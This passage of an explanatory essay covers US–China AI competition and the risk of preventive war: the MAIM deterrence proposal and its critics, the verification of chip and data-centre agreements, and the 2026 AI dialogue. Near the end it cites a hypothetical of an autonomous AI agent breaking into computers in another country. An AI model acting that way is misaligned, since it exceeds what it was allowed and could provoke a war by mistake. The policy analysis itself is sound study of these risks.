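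Poor visibility also makes an attack less likely, because a government cannot respond to a lead it does not see. But Rendall and colleagues warn that poor visibility can make war more likely, because two governments may look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. A government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems.

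The most important restraint is that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to end the rival's AI programme, in which case the attacker would have risked its own cities for a short delay.

### What could change a government's mind?

If an intelligence explosion were evident, rivals would both see it and believe it was happening. Rendall and colleagues think that China or the United States might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The comparison is useful but imperfect. In 1962 President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and a rough idea of when they would be ready, yet he chose a naval blockade over an air strike. A government watching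 a foreign AI project would probably have less certain evidence and no obvious equivalent of a blockade.

A rival government might also have less time. If the period before a point of no return is as short as Brundage warns in the Perry World House volume, a government that becomes convinced late may have no chance to try milder measures first. Very rapid progress is the evidence most likely to convince it, and would also suggest that it has little time left.

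A crisis over Taiwan could also make an attack more likely. Factories on the island make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into war. Delaney adds that if fighting had already begun, further attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. In the example, c is the *additional* cost of attacking, which is smaller for two countries already at war because they have already incurred some of the costs of fighting. AI might therefore be one motive among several in a war that started over something else.

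Burdette and Demelash of RAND developed a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The newsletter Import AI discusses the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and gives the short answer that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

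Import AI describes a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. If they explain how much AI could change the world, they may give a frightened government a reason to attack. If they keep quiet, they have to hope that the machines will bring stability. Keeping quiet looks like the worse choice, because governments will notice powerful AI eventually, and one that notices late will have had no time to negotiate. But the risk of provoking an attack is a reason for advisers not to claim more certainty about decisive advantage than the evidence supports.

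### Deterring the race itself

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the motive for preventive attack to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every state knows that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so no state gains by making one. They claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position and propose ways to make it more stable. Governments would build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and tell one another how they would escalate.

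The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | To destroy the attacker's society | To stop or delay the rival's AI project |
| When does it act? | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival gains dominance |
| How visible is the trigger? | Very: missiles in flight or nuclear explosions | Poorly: progress in research, much of it secret and gradual |
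| Can it repeat the threat? | Hardly, since a full exchange leaves little to threaten | Yes, but the target can learn to protect itself |

The worse the threatened penalty, the less likely it has to be to deter the leading state. Suppose that winning the race would be worth 10 to that state, and that sabotage would waste an investment worth 1. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, racing is worth 10(1 − s) − s on average, and giving up is worth 0. The leading state should keep racing unless s is above 91 percent. If the penalty were a nuclear war, with a loss of 100 instead of 1, a probability above 9 percent would be enough to deter it.

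Repeated attempts make up for part of this weakness. An attempt that works 60 percent of the time falls well short of 91 percent, but if a rival can make three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 94 percent. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the target will repair whatever vulnerability the first one exposed. A government that expected only one good opportunity might also act too early.

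Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. A six-month delay would cancel almost all of the present American lead.

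Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would delay the American project and the United States would not back down. Nuclear war seems most likely to begin in this outcome, but the two countries could still stop well short of one, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. All these numbers are one analyst's judgements about a future in which the United States tries to build superintelligence alone.

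### The critics of MAIM

Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether any state could get far enough ahead in AI, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. In their essay replying to these and other critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country that fully automated AI research could leap ahead, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that this won't work. This argument gives governments good reason to worry, but it does not show that the leap is likely.

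Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments have enough foresight to take drastic action, as did David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little prompting to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. Their reply shows that a government would have options ready, but it is less convincing as evidence that a president or party leader would use them against a nuclear power.

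In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. Abecassis also thinks the punishment is too small to stop a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop the race, because the threat slows the racing state by forcing it to spend money on protection, and may steer it away from the riskiest kinds of research. They add that if the state protects its projects and refuses all talks, its rivals will have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

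That last claim is unsafe. A government might guard its data centres against thieves or saboteurs, and it might refuse inspections to protect commercial secrets. If its rivals treat these precautions as proof of aggression, MAIM will cause the kind of misunderstanding it is meant to prevent.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAD relies on certain retaliation and on knowing who attacked, and that MAIM would have neither. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage works by stopping the project, whoever carries it out. This is true of a single act of sabotage, but they also want states to use small acts of sabotage to signal growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. A victim that does not know who sent the signal cannot respond to it sensibly, and might blame the wrong country.

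Critics also say that MAIM has no clear *red lines*, or thresholds that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. They add that vague red lines can still deter. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. But bringing down a power grid is a sudden event, while a country can automate research and add computing power in small steps, as Delaney observes.

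Abecassis raises the opposite worry, that automated research might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts this takes months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. An earlier red line would give states more time to respond but would also cover more ordinary research, so they would risk a war over projects that posed no threat.

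Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warn that states might attack too soon because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is self-defence rather than aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They agree that premature attacks are a danger but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create the danger even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are partly right, but they also expect and want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in the name of self-preservation. If that happened, governments would find it easier to justify an attack based on a mistake.

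MAIM would also require countries to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that people who favour it might oppose the highest level of security for AI projects, so that rivals could see the work and would not need to use force. But weak security also helps thieves, and Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for the most capable models to keep them away from terrorists. A government would therefore need security that stops criminals but that its most capable rival could still get past.

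Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to be temporary, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They concede that a nuclear power with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Safety without threats

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries build, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this worked, the United States would have less to lose from a rival's lead, and so less reason to attack. But strong American defences might not reassure a rival that feared an American lead.

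*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM's threats of preventive war. Restraint and assurance bring back the commitment problem, because each side must trust the other to keep holding back when it no longer has to.

### What could an agreement check?

Inspectors could help with this problem, since a state does not have to trust a promise that it can check. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify the location of AI chips, as well as AI systems that could help inspect data centres. Chips and data centres are easier to monitor than ideas because they are physical and a project needs them in large numbers.

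An agreement would have to reveal cheating early enough for other countries to respond. Suppose a cheating country would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, inspectors would notice after three, and other countries would need six more to respond. They would have three months to spare. If better algorithms cut the 12 months to six, the same response would come three months too late. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will eventually improve enough for people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, any limit based on counting chips will become less reliable each year.

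Governments would also have to accept the inspections. Rendall and colleagues warn that proposals for international control of AI face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans for atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have taken charge of dangerous nuclear work while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were in place. A lagging state might likewise reject an AI agreement that left the leader's best systems running.

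Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other measures fail, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing safety research would similarly show goodwill. It would not limit how far ahead one country could get, but it might make the rival slightly less suspicious of the lead.

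### Why would the leading state sign?

A state that expects to win the race has less reason to accept limits than one that expects to lose. The main reason it might accept them is that the race could start a war. Suppose that getting everything is worth 1 to the leading state, and that an agreement and a balance of power are each worth 0.5. If racing offers a 60 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise leaves power balanced, it is worth 0.8 on average before counting the risk of war. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 5, the leading state should prefer the agreement once racing adds more than 6 percentage points to the chance of such a war.

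Delaney thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. The United States could also meet most of its goals if China remained a great power. If China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably be willing to limit its own in return for an American slowdown. But if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate.

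Politics could still prevent a deal. Delaney warns that giving in to threats might look weak and so strengthen those who preferred confrontation. An American government might get around this by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. Chinese officials, meanwhile, naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

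### Where the US–China talks stand

Sullivan was describing a 2024 meeting in Switzerland between the United States and China, where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments nevertheless agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

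The United States and China held the first AI dialogue of the new series in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. After a summit later that month, both governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The main difference is that the American one calls AI in general "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

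The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could help prevent a war by mistake. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that either country might use it when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computers in the other. Without a warning, the victim might think the other government had ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. But Triolo points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones to pass on.

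In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

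The Shenzhen understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments fully complied, a human could still order a preventive attack.

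UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. None of the measures announced by then limits how large a lead either country may build, so they do not reduce the commitment problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA quotes, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. This belief makes it harder to agree on limits, but also gives China a reason to keep competing instead of attacking.
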